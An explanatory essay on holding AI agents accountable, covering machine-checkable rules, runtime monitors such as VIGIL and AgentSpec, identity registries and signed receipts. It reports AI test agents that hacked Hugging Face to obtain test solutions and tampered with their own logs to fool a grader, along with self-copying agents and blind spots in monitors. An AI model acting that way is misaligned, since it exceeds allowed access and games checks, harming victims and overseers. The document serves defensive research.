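# Machine-checkable norms, identity registries and partial anonymity for AI agents

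## Why it is hard to hold an AI agent to account

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions, such as sending messages, filling in forms or making payments. It usually acts for a person or organisation, called its *principal*, who may be legally responsible for what the agent does. The *deployer* is the organisation that runs the system for its users. A *counterparty* is anyone the agent deals with, whether a person, an online service or another agent. Agents now work on the open internet, where a counterparty often cannot tell who is behind an agent or which rules it follows.

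Researchers and companies have proposed several remedies. Some write rules of conduct precisely enough for a program to check. Others build registries that issue identifiers to agents, which can help an injured party trace an agent to someone responsible. Still others work on partial anonymity, which hides the principal from some parties, or under some conditions, while keeping a chosen fact about the agent provable.

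Suppose that a woman called Ana wants to rent a flat. Her agent searches the listings on a booking platform, asks landlords for viewings, and pays a holding deposit on the flat she likes. Ana would rather the platform did not learn her name. Three rules apply to her agent:

- R1: Pay no deposit before verifying that the landlord owns the flat.
- R2: Send at most three viewing requests a day to any landlord.
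- R3: Treat landlords fairly.

Rules like these, which state what an agent must, may or must not do, are called *norms*. R2 is *machine-checkable* because a program can decide whether the agent kept it by counting the requests in the *trace*, the time-ordered record of the agent's actions and the events around them. R1 is also machine-checkable if the trace has a trustworthy entry for the ownership check. There is no agreed test for R3.

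### What sets an agent apart from older software

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, distinguish agents from chatbots and traditional software. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with its user, an agent deals directly with the world, for instance with a flight-booking site. Unlike traditional software, it can also adapt to instructions that leave much of the task open. Ana may type only "find me a two-room flat near the hospital", and the agent decides which landlords to contact, what to write and what to offer. If it tells a landlord that Ana earns twice her real salary, neither Ana nor the deployer chose that lie, and each can blame the other.

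Copying makes this worse. A deployer can start thousands of *instances* of the same model, each a running copy of the AI system with its own user, history and tools. An agent can also copy itself to share out a task, and Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warned in *Visibility into AI Agents* that nobody had a method for determining when one had done so. If Ana's agent splits into ten copies and each sends the same landlord three requests, every copy has kept to the limit in R2, but the landlord has thirty messages from what look like ten strangers. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) add that agents can also fork into separate versions or merge, so an identity scheme may have to handle agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as agents that exist for 20 years.

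The number of companies involved also makes it hard to hold an agent to account. One firm may have trained the model behind Ana's agent, while a second runs the agent and a third rents out the servers. The booking platform carries the messages, and a payment company moves the deposit. The deployer can generally see everything the agent puts out, as Chan and colleagues note in the 2024 paper, but an outside service sees only the part that concerns it. If the deposit ends up with a fraudster, three different companies may hold the records of the landlord's messages, the ownership check and the payment. Some users assemble and run agents themselves, in which case no deployer holds the full record.

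Finally, there may be nobody to sue. An agent is not a legal entity, so anyone with a grievance against one needs to find the person or company behind it. Hadfield and colleagues describe two ways this search can fail: a malicious principal may cover their tracks, or an AI system with no human principal may run itself on poorly monitored computers. The first is the more ordinary worry and needs no new technology, while the second is still hypothetical. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) imagines an agent that controls its own cryptocurrency wallet and copies itself to a rented server. Lopez, who founded an advocacy group called the AI Rights Institute, concedes that nobody has yet documented such a system but sees no technical obstacle to one.

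It is hard to say how many AI agents are in use. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half the traffic reaching sites on the internet infrastructure company's network is now automated, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part of it. The sample is large, since more than a fifth of the web sits behind that network. But automated traffic includes much more than agents that act for someone. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, written for Cloudflare by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, attributes 52% of requests from web crawlers in June 2026 to the collection of training data for AI models. Such a crawler might copy a landlord's listing into a training set, whereas an agent might ask the landlord for a viewing on someone's behalf.

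### The attack on Hugging Face

A detailed record of an attack may not identify who was responsible, as an incident in July 2026 showed. On July 16, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where AI developers share models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems and that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack from end to end. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, from which the company's own AI tools reconstructed the timeline in hours instead of days. But the company still did not know which model had powered the agents or, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out, who was responsible.

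Five days later, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) stated that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been running them through an internal test of hacking ability, and they had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions.

Even with access to its own systems, OpenAI took four days after the public announcement to recognise that the agents were its own. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI was in touch with Hugging Face on the day of the disclosure, evidently without suspecting its own models. It began a separate investigation into a break-in on its own infrastructure and found some Hugging Face credentials, which it asked Hugging Face to revoke on July 20. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the attacker had used them. OpenAI realised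 only then that the two investigations concerned the same incident. The discovery depended on a chance match between credentials, and if the attacker had not wanted to come forward, Hugging Face might have been unable to identify it from the 17,000 events.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI on September 29, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's complaint describes about 700 agents and an intrusion that lasted roughly two and a half days. The state wants the court to stop the alleged practices, impose civil penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each proven violation, and make the defendants give up any profits from the practices. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging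 Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

Lopez concludes that California could sue because the agents belonged to a known company. That is right, but this only identifies a defendant and doesn't settle whether the company is liable. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) mentions a 2025 California law that prevents defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. The law is less settled elsewhere. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

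### Three questions that people run together

Talk of "accountable agents" usually mixes three questions. What did the agent do? Who answers for it? Who may learn that person's name?

Judging what an agent did requires a trace of its actions and norms to compare it with. If the norms are machine-checkable, a program can make the comparison. For example, it can check the day's messages to determine whether Ana's agent kept R2. But whoever controls the trace has a good deal of power over the verdict. Lopez recounts that the OpenAI agents also tried to tamper with their own records to fool an automated grader. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. A norm is of little use to outsiders if the party under suspicion decides what goes into the record or how much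 of it they see.

Law and institutions decide who answers for an agent, and registries help by connecting the agent to a person or company. That connection doesn't necessarily settle who is to blame. In an example from Chan and colleagues, an employee uses an agent at work, and part of the responsibility might fall on a manager who reviews the agent's actions and on the corporation that employs them both. Ana, the deployer and the firm that trained the model could all bear responsibility for Ana's agent, and a registry entry gives the landlord a person or company to start with.

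Confusing what an agent did with who is responsible for it can cause harm. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to how companies and officials described the Hugging Face attack. They argue that investigators who study the model's behaviour but neglect the test environment and management's decisions risk helping the company defend itself. Even a perfect log of the agents' actions would not answer this objection, because the objection concerns decisions that people made before the agents acted.

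An agent's principal can be accountable without being publicly known. Similarly, a passer-by can't identify a driver from a number plate, but the authorities can look it up. Chan and colleagues (2025) use the term *identity binding* for authenticating an identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. Neither step makes the identity public. The link may be open only to authorised parties, for example for legal action, or it may reveal a single fact, such as that a real person is responsible for the agent. Partial anonymity involves designing such arrangements. Ana's landlord needs to be sure that someone can reach her if there is a problem with the deposit, but the platform doesn't need her name.

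Any one of these questions can have a good answer while the others have none. A landlord may have proof that an agent broke R2 but nobody to complain to. A registry may hold Ana's passport details although no one has checked whether her agent pays deposits too early. The questions are still connected. To enforce R2, a landlord must be able to recognise the same agent when it writes again, which requires a stable identifier but not a name. And a full trace of Ana's search, with its streets, budgets and free afternoons, might identify her even if it omits her name.

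### Agent infrastructure

Most current proposals build on ideas that took shape in 2024 and 2025. In a 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues asked for *visibility*, meaning information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They assessed three ways to get it: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. They thought the effects on privacy and the concentration of power needed more study first, so they did not call for immediate adoption. Another 2024 paper led by Chan proposed IDs for AI systems.

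The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues groups these pieces under the name *agent infrastructure*, defined as "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that mediate and influence how agents interact with their surroundings. Much safety research instead changes the agent itself, for example by training it to follow instructions. In road traffic, that would be like training drivers, while infrastructure corresponds to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. Good training may well make Ana's agent fair and careful, but a landlord who receives its message can't see how it was trained.

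The paper gives infrastructure three functions: attributing actions and properties to particular agents or people, shaping how agents interact with others, and detecting and remedying harm. Attribution includes identity binding, agent IDs, and certification, which means making and verifying claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use. The third function includes systems for reporting incidents and for undoing an agent's actions.

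Some of this is useful even if only one company adopts it. A deployer that can undo its agent's mistakes benefits at once, but an ID is worthless until counterparties recognise it. This is a serious obstacle for registries in particular, and no single deployer can remove it. Work on a shared design continues. Hadfield and colleagues describe a workshop in August 2026 where participants sketched a scheme that ties agents to people through pseudonyms.

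### The cryptographic tools

The technical proposals lean on a handful of tools from cryptography, all of them older than today's agents.

A *digital signature* is data that software computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. If Ana's agent signs "Viewing request, 12 Mill Lane, Tuesday at five", the landlord can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those words. The signature does not reveal who the holder is, and a thief who copies the secret key can produce equally valid signatures.

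A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file, and with a good hash function it is practically impossible to produce two different files with the same fingerprint. If Ana's agent sends the landlord a hash of its log every evening, the landlord can detect later changes to the log because the hashes will no longer match. But the landlord can't use the hashes to detect entries that were false when the agent first wrote them.

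A *certificate* is a statement, signed by an organisation that others trust, that a particular public key belongs to a named holder. Web browsers use certificates to check that they have reached the real booking platform, and the company that runs Ana's agent could have one too. But a certificate for Ana herself would reveal her name, which she wants to keep private.

A *credential* is a signed statement about its holder that can omit the holder's name. Ana's bank, which has seen her passport, could sign the statement "a verified person stands behind the agent with this key", and a platform that trusts the bank could accept it. But if the agent shows the same credential on two platforms, they can compare records and discover that they have the same customer.

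A *zero-knowledge proof* shows someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ana's agent could prove to the platform that it holds a valid credential from a recognised bank without handing the credential over, so the platform would get neither her name nor a serial number to match against another site's records. The proof would still succeed if the bank had issued the credential on the basis of a borrowed passport.

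## Rules for agents that a machine can check

A machine-checkable norm has four parts. A condition determines when the norm applies. A duty or ban specifies what the agent must or must not do then. A deadline or exception limits the duty or ban. A procedure takes a trace and returns "kept", "broken" or "undecided". For example, R2 applies whenever Ana's agent wants to ask a landlord for a viewing, and it bans a fourth request until midnight.

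The verdict "undecided" is necessary because a *monitor*, a program that compares a trace with norms, often runs while the agent is still working. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) adopts a definition from software verification, in which the verdict is "kept" if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the norm, "broken" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise. One of its examples is a rule that a company must eventually pay any valid invoice it receives. The verdict on this rule is always "undecided", because the company might still pay an outstanding invoice later, and another invoice might arrive after it pays. If the rule set a deadline of thirty days, the verdict would become "broken" on day 31 if an invoice was still unpaid.

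A principle such as "respect human dignity" is not machine-checkable, because nobody has a procedure for deciding from a trace whether an agent followed it. A trained disposition also differs from a machine-checkable rule. Anthropic's Constitutional AI trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers using written principles, which shapes what the model tends to do. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) contrasts this with rules that separate machinery enforces at runtime, regardless of what the agent tends to do. An access permission determines whether an account may perform an action on a resource. Ana's agent needs permission to make payments to do its job, but R1 concerns what the agent did before it paid, which a permission system doesn't normally check.

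Before language models existed, researchers on *normative multi-agent systems* treated obligations and prohibitions as objects that software could represent and enforce. *Electronic institutions*, which go back to about 2001, were software environments that had machine-readable roles and norms, admitted agents and applied sanctions. Ghoroghi recounts this history and takes from it the difference between *regimentation*, which makes a violation impossible, and *enforcement*, which detects and punishes it. A payment company would regiment R1 by refusing every deposit without an ownership check on file, and a platform would enforce R2 by suspending an agent after its fourth message to a landlord.

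### Checking Ana's three rules

R1 concerns the order of events, and *temporal logic* adds symbols for order to ordinary logic. Write □ for "always" and ◇⁻ for "at some earlier point". R1 then becomes:

□ (pay → ◇⁻ verified)

In other words, whenever the agent pays, it has already verified ownership. Suppose Ana's agent sends two viewing requests, pays the deposit, and only then checks who owns the flat.

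| Step | Event | Verdict on R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | undecided |
| 2 | request | undecided |
| 3 | pay | broken |
| 4 | verify | broken |

The verification at step 4 comes too late, because no later event can put a verification before the payment at step 3. If the agent had verified at step 3 and paid at step 4, the verdict would have become "kept" at step 3, because any later payment would have come after a verification.

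In this version of R1, the formula is still true if the agent verifies the owner of 12 Mill Lane and then pays a deposit on a flat in Station Road. A usable version has to require the payment and the verification to be for the same flat.

R2 needs only a counter of viewing requests for each landlord and each day. The verdict becomes "broken" when the counter reaches four, and "kept" if the day ends with three or fewer. In the trace above, the counter stops at two. Somebody still has to decide whose requests to include. A single counter for everything sent on Ana's behalf would catch the thirty messages from ten copies of her agent, which a separate counter for each copy would miss.

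R3, the rule about treating landlords fairly, fits neither method. The formula for R1 works because "pay" and "verify" are events that a trace can contain, whereas "was unfair" is usually a judgement on several events and the reasons for them, so there is no event for a counter to count. A program could easily check a substitute such as "answer every landlord within 24 hours", but an agent could follow that rule while lying to every landlord about a rival offer, and another could break it because Ana was in hospital. The substitute loses two things that people want from the word "fair", which covers wrongs that nobody listed in advance and allows for good excuses.

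### Turning a log into events

Even R1 is harder to check in practice than in the trace above, where an event is already labelled "verify". A real agent leaves messages, web pages and calls to other software, and something has to decide whether any of them counts as an ownership check.

In the method of Alamdari and colleagues, a *labelling function*, which can be a language model, marks which facts hold at each step, such as "the agent paid". A conventional program then tracks the order of events by rewriting the rule after each step into whatever still has to hold. For one flat, R1 amounts to "no payment until ownership is verified". A viewing request leaves the rule unchanged, a verification turns it into "true", and a payment before verification turns it into "false". Alamdari and colleagues prove that the verdicts "kept" and "broken" are always correct if the labels are perfect, but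 a language model can mislabel steps.

Tests of the method, called TRAC, used logs of language-model agents in three text-based environments, where the agents delivered packages by truck, cooked a meal or measured something with a thermometer. The rules concerned order, for example that one package should arrive before another. The baseline was language models that read the whole log and judged it directly. With TRAC doing the temporal reasoning, even small labelling models matched or beat the largest judges. The judges became less accurate as related events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. But the answers counted as correct came from TRAC's own rewriting program, run on perfect labels, so the result is good evidence about reading logs and doesn't show whether the formulas captured what the rules meant.

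### SLEEC rules and how they conflict

Rules that each look sensible can be impossible to follow together. The most developed method for finding such cases comes from robotics research and uses *SLEEC rules* (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural). *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Cavalcanti, 2025) gives the language these rules are written in a formal meaning and applies it to a firefighting drone and a robot that helps people dress. A rule has the form "when this event happens, do that within so many minutes, unless some condition holds". An "unless" clause can cancel the duty or replace it with another.

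*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn a principle into such a rule. The process starts with a list of what the agent can perceive and do. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users then look for a concrete proxy for each principle. For a home-care robot, the proxy for autonomy is the user's assent, which the robot can detect by voice recognition. Software then checks the rules for defects, engineers build them into the agent, and the last step is to verify that the agent complies.

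The software looks for conflicts between rules, and two of the robot's rules can conflict. If the smoke detector goes off, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. If the user is lying on the floor, it must call within four minutes if the user assents, and otherwise must not call during those four minutes. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by minute three, but the fall rule bans calls until minute four. Calinescu and colleagues remove the conflict by cutting the ban to one minute.

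Software can find such a conflict in two ways. The first translates the rules into a mathematical model of processes with a ticking clock. A *model checker*, a program that searches the possible sequences of events, then looks for pairs of rules that an agent cannot always obey together. The second examines the whole rule set at once. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) introduced this approach and a tool for it, LEGOS-SLEEC, which turns each question about the rules into a question of *satisfiability*, meaning whether any history of events meets all of a given set of constraints.

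Suppose someone adds a rule that Ana's agent may send a landlord at most five requests a day. To check whether the rule is redundant, the tool looks for a history that breaks it but obeys all the other rules. No such history exists, because six requests would already break R2, so the new rule is redundant. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same kind of query to find two kinds of conflict. In a *vacuous conflict*, triggering a rule always leads to a clash with other rules. A *situational conflict* arises only after certain events. For example, if Ana also told her agent to pay any deposit within two hours of a landlord's acceptance, that order would clash with R1 whenever the ownership register took a day to answer.

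The tool also checks for rule sets that are too weak or too strict, which makes five checks in total in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025). The fall rule was too strict. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule banned the robot from calling for help when a user was unconscious. Calinescu and colleagues repaired it by applying the ban only if the user is responsive. The robot therefore needs a new way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes another conflict, in which a patient's new consent settings take effect while a robot is tracking the patient's vital signs outdoors. The robot is no longer allowed to track them, but stopping would defeat its monitoring goal, so its controller gets stuck.

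These checks take place before the agent starts work, but in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues enforce SLEEC rules while a robot is running. If several "unless" clauses apply, the last one in the list wins. The researchers took nine rules for a robot in a rehabilitation centre and generated 750 random situations, each with a list of the duties that should follow. The software chose the right duties in all 750 cases, with an average delay of 76.1 milliseconds. The researchers did not compare it with any other system. In larger artificial rule sets, the rule engine's processing time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. The perfect score shows that the software applies the rules as written. The researchers simulated what the robot perceived, so the test did not establish whether a real robot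 would notice that a patient was in pain.

### AgentSpec and VIGIL

Software agents need rules about payments, files and messages. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes an early language for writing them. Each rule names a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, when the agent is about to transfer money, the rule checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, asks the user for confirmation. Other rules can stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider its plan. A rule takes effect after the agent proposes an action and before the agent carries it out.

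Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent and found that its checks took milliseconds. They report that it stopped more than 90% of unsafe code runs on a benchmark of 25 types of risky programming task. A simulated household robot carried out none of the dangerous instructions with AgentSpec, compared with up to 79% in some categories without it, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. A self-driving system using AgentSpec complied with traffic law in all eight test scenarios.

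These results are strong, but the researchers wrote the rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks, so the tests are little evidence of how well the rules handle dangers that nobody foresaw. The coding rules also flagged 333 programs, of which human reviewers let 58 run because they were harmless, including every flagged program in four of the risk categories. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

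An AgentSpec rule applies to one proposed action at a time, but R1 depends on an earlier action. In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for rules like R1. It is meant for agents that use *skills*, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that a user can add to an agent. A skill's documentation often contains rules such as "validate the file before releasing it", but usually nothing enforces them.

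VIGIL's policy language has six basic forms:

- *absence*: an event must never happen;
- *precedence*: an event may happen only after another one;
- *response*: an event requires a later one;
- *bounded response*: the later event must come within a set number of steps;
- *resolution*: a matter must be settled by the end of the run, and only the final state counts;
- *until*: after a trigger, some action is off limits until another event occurs.

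A rule can also contain a variable, which fixes the gap in R1. The VIGIL version would be a precedence rule that lets the agent pay a deposit on flat *x* only after it has verified the owner of flat *x*.

In Ana's faulty trace, the agent has sent two requests and now proposes to pay a deposit on 12 Mill Lane. VIGIL holds the payment and writes the trace as a list of facts: events 1 and 2 are requests, and event 3 is a payment for 12 Mill Lane. It then turns the rule into a condition on each event. The condition on event 3 is that if it is a payment for 12 Mill Lane, then event 1 or event 2 verified the property's owner. An *SMT solver*, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, checks the facts and conditions. They contradict each other, so the payment would break the rule. The solver also returns a smallest set of conditions that contradicts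 the facts. Here that set contains only the condition on event 3, which identifies the payment as the action to block.

If a later event could still fulfil a duty, the method cannot judge whether the duty was breached until the run ends. The method also treats anything missing from the trace as something that did not happen, so if Ana's agent checked ownership by an unrecorded route, the check would not count.

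Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with three alternatives on 152 recorded runs of real agents, 72 of which broke a rule. Two of the alternatives were Progent, which allows or refuses individual tool calls, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that acted as judge and saw the whole trace.

| System | Violations caught (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude as judge | 48 | 5 |
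| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL took 4.38 seconds per run on average. The solver took 0.27 seconds of this, and a language model took nearly all the rest to translate the written rules into the policy language. A deployer could translate the rules for each skill once and reuse the result.

The gap in the table depends on the kind of rule. On two other benchmarks, where a single action usually reveals the violation, VIGIL's lead over the next best system was very small. Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.6, and a newer judge might miss fewer violations. But the rules that matter to Ana's landlord are about order, and AgentSpec missed more than half of the violations in the test built around such rules.

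VIGIL's own errors had two sources. It missed violations when the important steps took place inside a script. In one case, a script wrote an archive and deleted the original file without the required integrity check, but the trace showed only that the agent had run a script. Some false alarms came from mistakes in translating the rules. One rule restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the language model dropped the word "bulk", so the monitor flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

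The researchers also tested VIGIL on 216 runs with skills published by companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, using harmless stand-ins for the external software. It raised 44 alerts, of which they confirmed 34. One involved a rule much like R1. Databricks' instructions required the agent to stop if a piece of software was missing or out of date, but the agent carried on after its version check failed.

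### Combining monitors

To check R1, a monitor needs a record of earlier events. R2 requires a counter, and a rule about the wording of messages requires a monitor that can interpret text. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that connects different kinds of monitor to the same agent. The system gives each monitor only the information it needs and translates the monitors' verdicts into a common form before allowing or blocking an action.

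In the main experiment, an agent repaired a computer system and then sent out a report. A temporal monitor allowed a repair only if an approval had come within the last six steps and a backup within the last three. It also blocked reports labeled secret. A separate program checked each report's destination and text. Six of the 34 test requests were unsafe. All six went through with neither check in place, two with either check alone, and none with both. No configuration blocked any of the 28 safe requests. In a separate speed test, one monitor added about 0.3 milliseconds to each action and eight added about 0.9, though these monitors did no real analysis. Ferrando scripted the requests, so the experiment shows that the parts work together but not how often real agents would get past them.

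The paper's more useful contribution is the precise result that no monitor can always be right if two traces look the same to it but call for different verdicts. Ferrando shows this with an approval for one incident followed by a report on another. The monitor could not see which incident each event belonged to, so it let the report through. Removing the addresses from Ana's trace to protect her privacy would likewise make a check on Mill Lane followed by a payment for Station Road look like a check and a payment for the same flat. Whoever decides what to hide from a monitor therefore also determines which norms it can check.

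Ferrando also distinguishes an attempt from its effect. If a monitor blocks Ana's premature payment, it should keep a record of the attempt, even though the deposit never left her account. If it permanently marked R1 as "broken" because of that attempt, it would also refuse the proper payment an hour later, after the ownership check.

### Language models as judges of many rules

Many rules about language are hard to express as formulas but are not as vague as R3. A language model can reasonably be asked, "Does the message tell the landlord that the sender is an AI system?", and any careful reader could answer from the trace. But agents are subject to many such rules. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a chatbot New York City used to advise businesses was subject to more than 2,000.

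Their verifier processes a conversation once, then answers many questions about it at the same time, each in its own branch, so the answer to one cannot influence another. Each answer is "yes", "no" or "not applicable". On one high-end graphics processor, the larger version answered 1,000 questions about a conversation of roughly 4,000 tokens (units of text a little shorter than a word) in 1.81 seconds.

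The verifier was right 88.8% of the time on artificial conversations with questions drawn from regulations such as the EU's AI Act, compared with 83.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. However, the verifier had been trained on questions from the same regulations. Its lead was smaller on regulations new to it, where it scored 77.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.5%. The researchers also used DynaBench, a set of 543 conversations with about 14 rules each. They measured performance there by F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of alerts that are correct and has a maximum of 1. The verifier scored 0.885, and a larger general model, Google's Gemma 4, scored 0.922. When the verifier selected the three rules most likely to have been violated and Gemma examined only those, the score rose to 0.946.

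The hardest test used 50 real phone calls about insurance benefits. Even the best version approved about a fifth of the violations, mostly with high confidence, so a system that sends only doubtful cases to a human would miss most of them. Pitis and colleagues conclude that the method suits monitoring and escalation better than enforcement on its own. "Not applicable" also covers both cases where the rule did not apply and cases where the trace did not contain the answer, which an auditor would want to tell apart.

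### Why rare violations produce many false alarms

Violations are far more common in test sets than in ordinary life. Nearly half of the runs in the main VIGIL experiment contained a violation. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates what changes when violations are rare.

Suppose agents on a booking platform take 100,000 actions, and 0.1% of them, or 100, break a norm. A monitor that detects 99% of violations and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions will produce 99 correct alerts and 999 false ones. Only about 9% of its alerts will be for real violations.

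The monitor in this example is better than any that Li and colleagues tested. At VIGIL's measured rates, with one violation in every 1,000 runs, 100,000 runs would produce about 96 true alerts and 9,990 false ones. The real proportion would depend on the platform and its rules, but a monitor that blocks every action it flags would mostly block agents that had broken no rule.

How much this matters depends on the norm and on what happens after an alert. A counter for R2 rarely raises a false alarm if the trace is correct, because counting doesn't require interpreting meaning. For a norm that needs a language model's judgement, the platform could ask the user to confirm, as in AgentSpec's transfer rule, or send the case to a second checker. If the second checker also had a 1% false-alarm rate and its errors were independent of the first's, the 999 false alerts would fall to about ten. The actual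 reduction would probably be smaller, because two language models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes.

### The translation problem

The most serious objection to machine-checkable norms is that turning law and custom into rules is harder than checking whether agents follow them. If the rules misstate the law or custom, a monitor will apply them anyway.

In *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, De Vos, Fornara and colleagues say that laws are hard to compute with because they are written in natural language and refer to things that a computer may have no ready way to recognise. Custom is harder still, since much of it is unwritten. If a landlord tells Ana's agent, "Ask me again this evening about the flat upstairs," a fourth request would break R2 even though the landlord invited it. Whoever wrote R2 could add an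 exception for invitations, but would then have to define an invitation. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's 1950 remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable set of circumstances.

The experiments support the objection. The lost word "bulk" was a translation error. On DynaBench, Gemma scored 0.922 with the rules in their original wording and 0.807 after another language model had broken them down into yes-or-no questions. The conversations and the judge were the same, so the drop came from the change in the rules. Experts struggle as well. De Sanctis and colleagues asked four specialists which principles their robot's rules served. One rule stopped the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two of the specialists thought this protected the patient's autonomy, and another thought it merely met a legal requirement.

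One reply is that much useful regulation is already close to a procedure. "Do not ship before payment is confirmed" and "get human approval for transactions above $10,000", both from Alamdari and colleagues, lose little meaning when translated into a form a machine can check. The same is true of R1. The objection is weak for norms like these, which include many of the cases in which an agent can lose someone's money.

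Another reply is that people can find and correct translation errors once a rule is precise. The fall rule would have left unconscious people without help, and a program exposed the mistake before any robot used the rule. Rules can also improve with use. In the seminar report, Mehdi Dastani describes a method that revises bans with conditions and deadlines by comparing traces of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. In a traffic simulator, the revised rules served the system's goals much better than the originals. But somebody has to decide which traces were acceptable, and that is what is disputed about R3.

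The reply that concedes the most is to treat a verdict as evidence and let people decide the matter. De Vos and colleagues allow for justified deviations, where an agent breaks the computational rule because the rule left out something that the underlying norm permits. Ana's agent could then show the landlord's invitation and avoid a penalty for its fourth request. This position seems the most defensible, but people would have to hear the excuses, and with 999 false alerts for every 99 real ones, that could take a lot of people. It also means not automating R3. If a landlord felt that Ana's agent was unfair, a person would have to read the messages and decide.

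## Proving to outsiders that a rule was kept

If the company that runs Ana's agent also runs the monitor, a stranger has little reason to believe the monitor's report that the agent kept R1, because the company could be liable if the verdict were "broken". The stranger might be a landlord, or a payment company deciding whether to refund a deposit that went to a fraudster. Either would want evidence that the monitor checked R1 and not a looser rule, that it had the full record of the agent's actions, that nobody had altered its software, and that it ran before the money moved.

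Most agents supply very little proof that a rule was kept. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running agents and found that in all of them, only the *harness*, the software that drives the agent, writes the record. The researchers also gave records to language models and people. These readers could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs in ten, but the best of them noticed only half of the changes the researchers had secretly made to the records.

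### Signed receipts

A *receipt* is a signed record of an action and of the check it passed, which others can verify later. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a system called AgentBound that issues one for every action an agent proposes. AgentBound first collects three judgements. One is based on the permissions the principal gave the agent, another on a "constitution" of rules the principal wrote and signed, and the third on a contract in which the website describes what the action does, for example whether it is reversible. Each judgement is "permit", "review" or "deny", and AgentBound applies the strictest.

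A receipt for Ana's deposit might look like this. The values are invented, but the five parts are AgentBound's.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay a €600 holding deposit for 12 Mill Lane; risk: hard to reverse; context: ownership check at event 41 |
| Governance | Delegation d-207; constitution version 3 and its hash; site contract version 5 |
| Judgements | Delegation: permit; constitution, including R1: permit; site contract: permit |
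| Outcome | Permit |
| Signatures | Ana's agent, then the AgentBound service |

The agent signs the receipt first, and the AgentBound service then signs the receipt and the agent's signature together. If anyone later changes the amount or the verdict, the signatures no longer match. An auditor can also fetch the constitution, confirm that it has the hash in the receipt, and run the same action through the same rules to see whether they get the same verdict. This is good evidence of which rule the service applied, since a looser version would have a different hash, but the auditor still has to take event 41 as given.

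Kaul and colleagues assume that nobody has stolen the signing keys, that the agent cannot act without going through AgentBound, and that the service is honest. They have designed a benchmark for the system but have not yet reported results.

A dishonest deployer could still throw away an inconvenient receipt. A *hash chain* makes this harder by including each entry's hash in the next one:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

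Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, hᵢ is its hash, SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Deleting the third of ten entries breaks the chain at the fourth, but deleting the tenth leaves a valid chain of nine.
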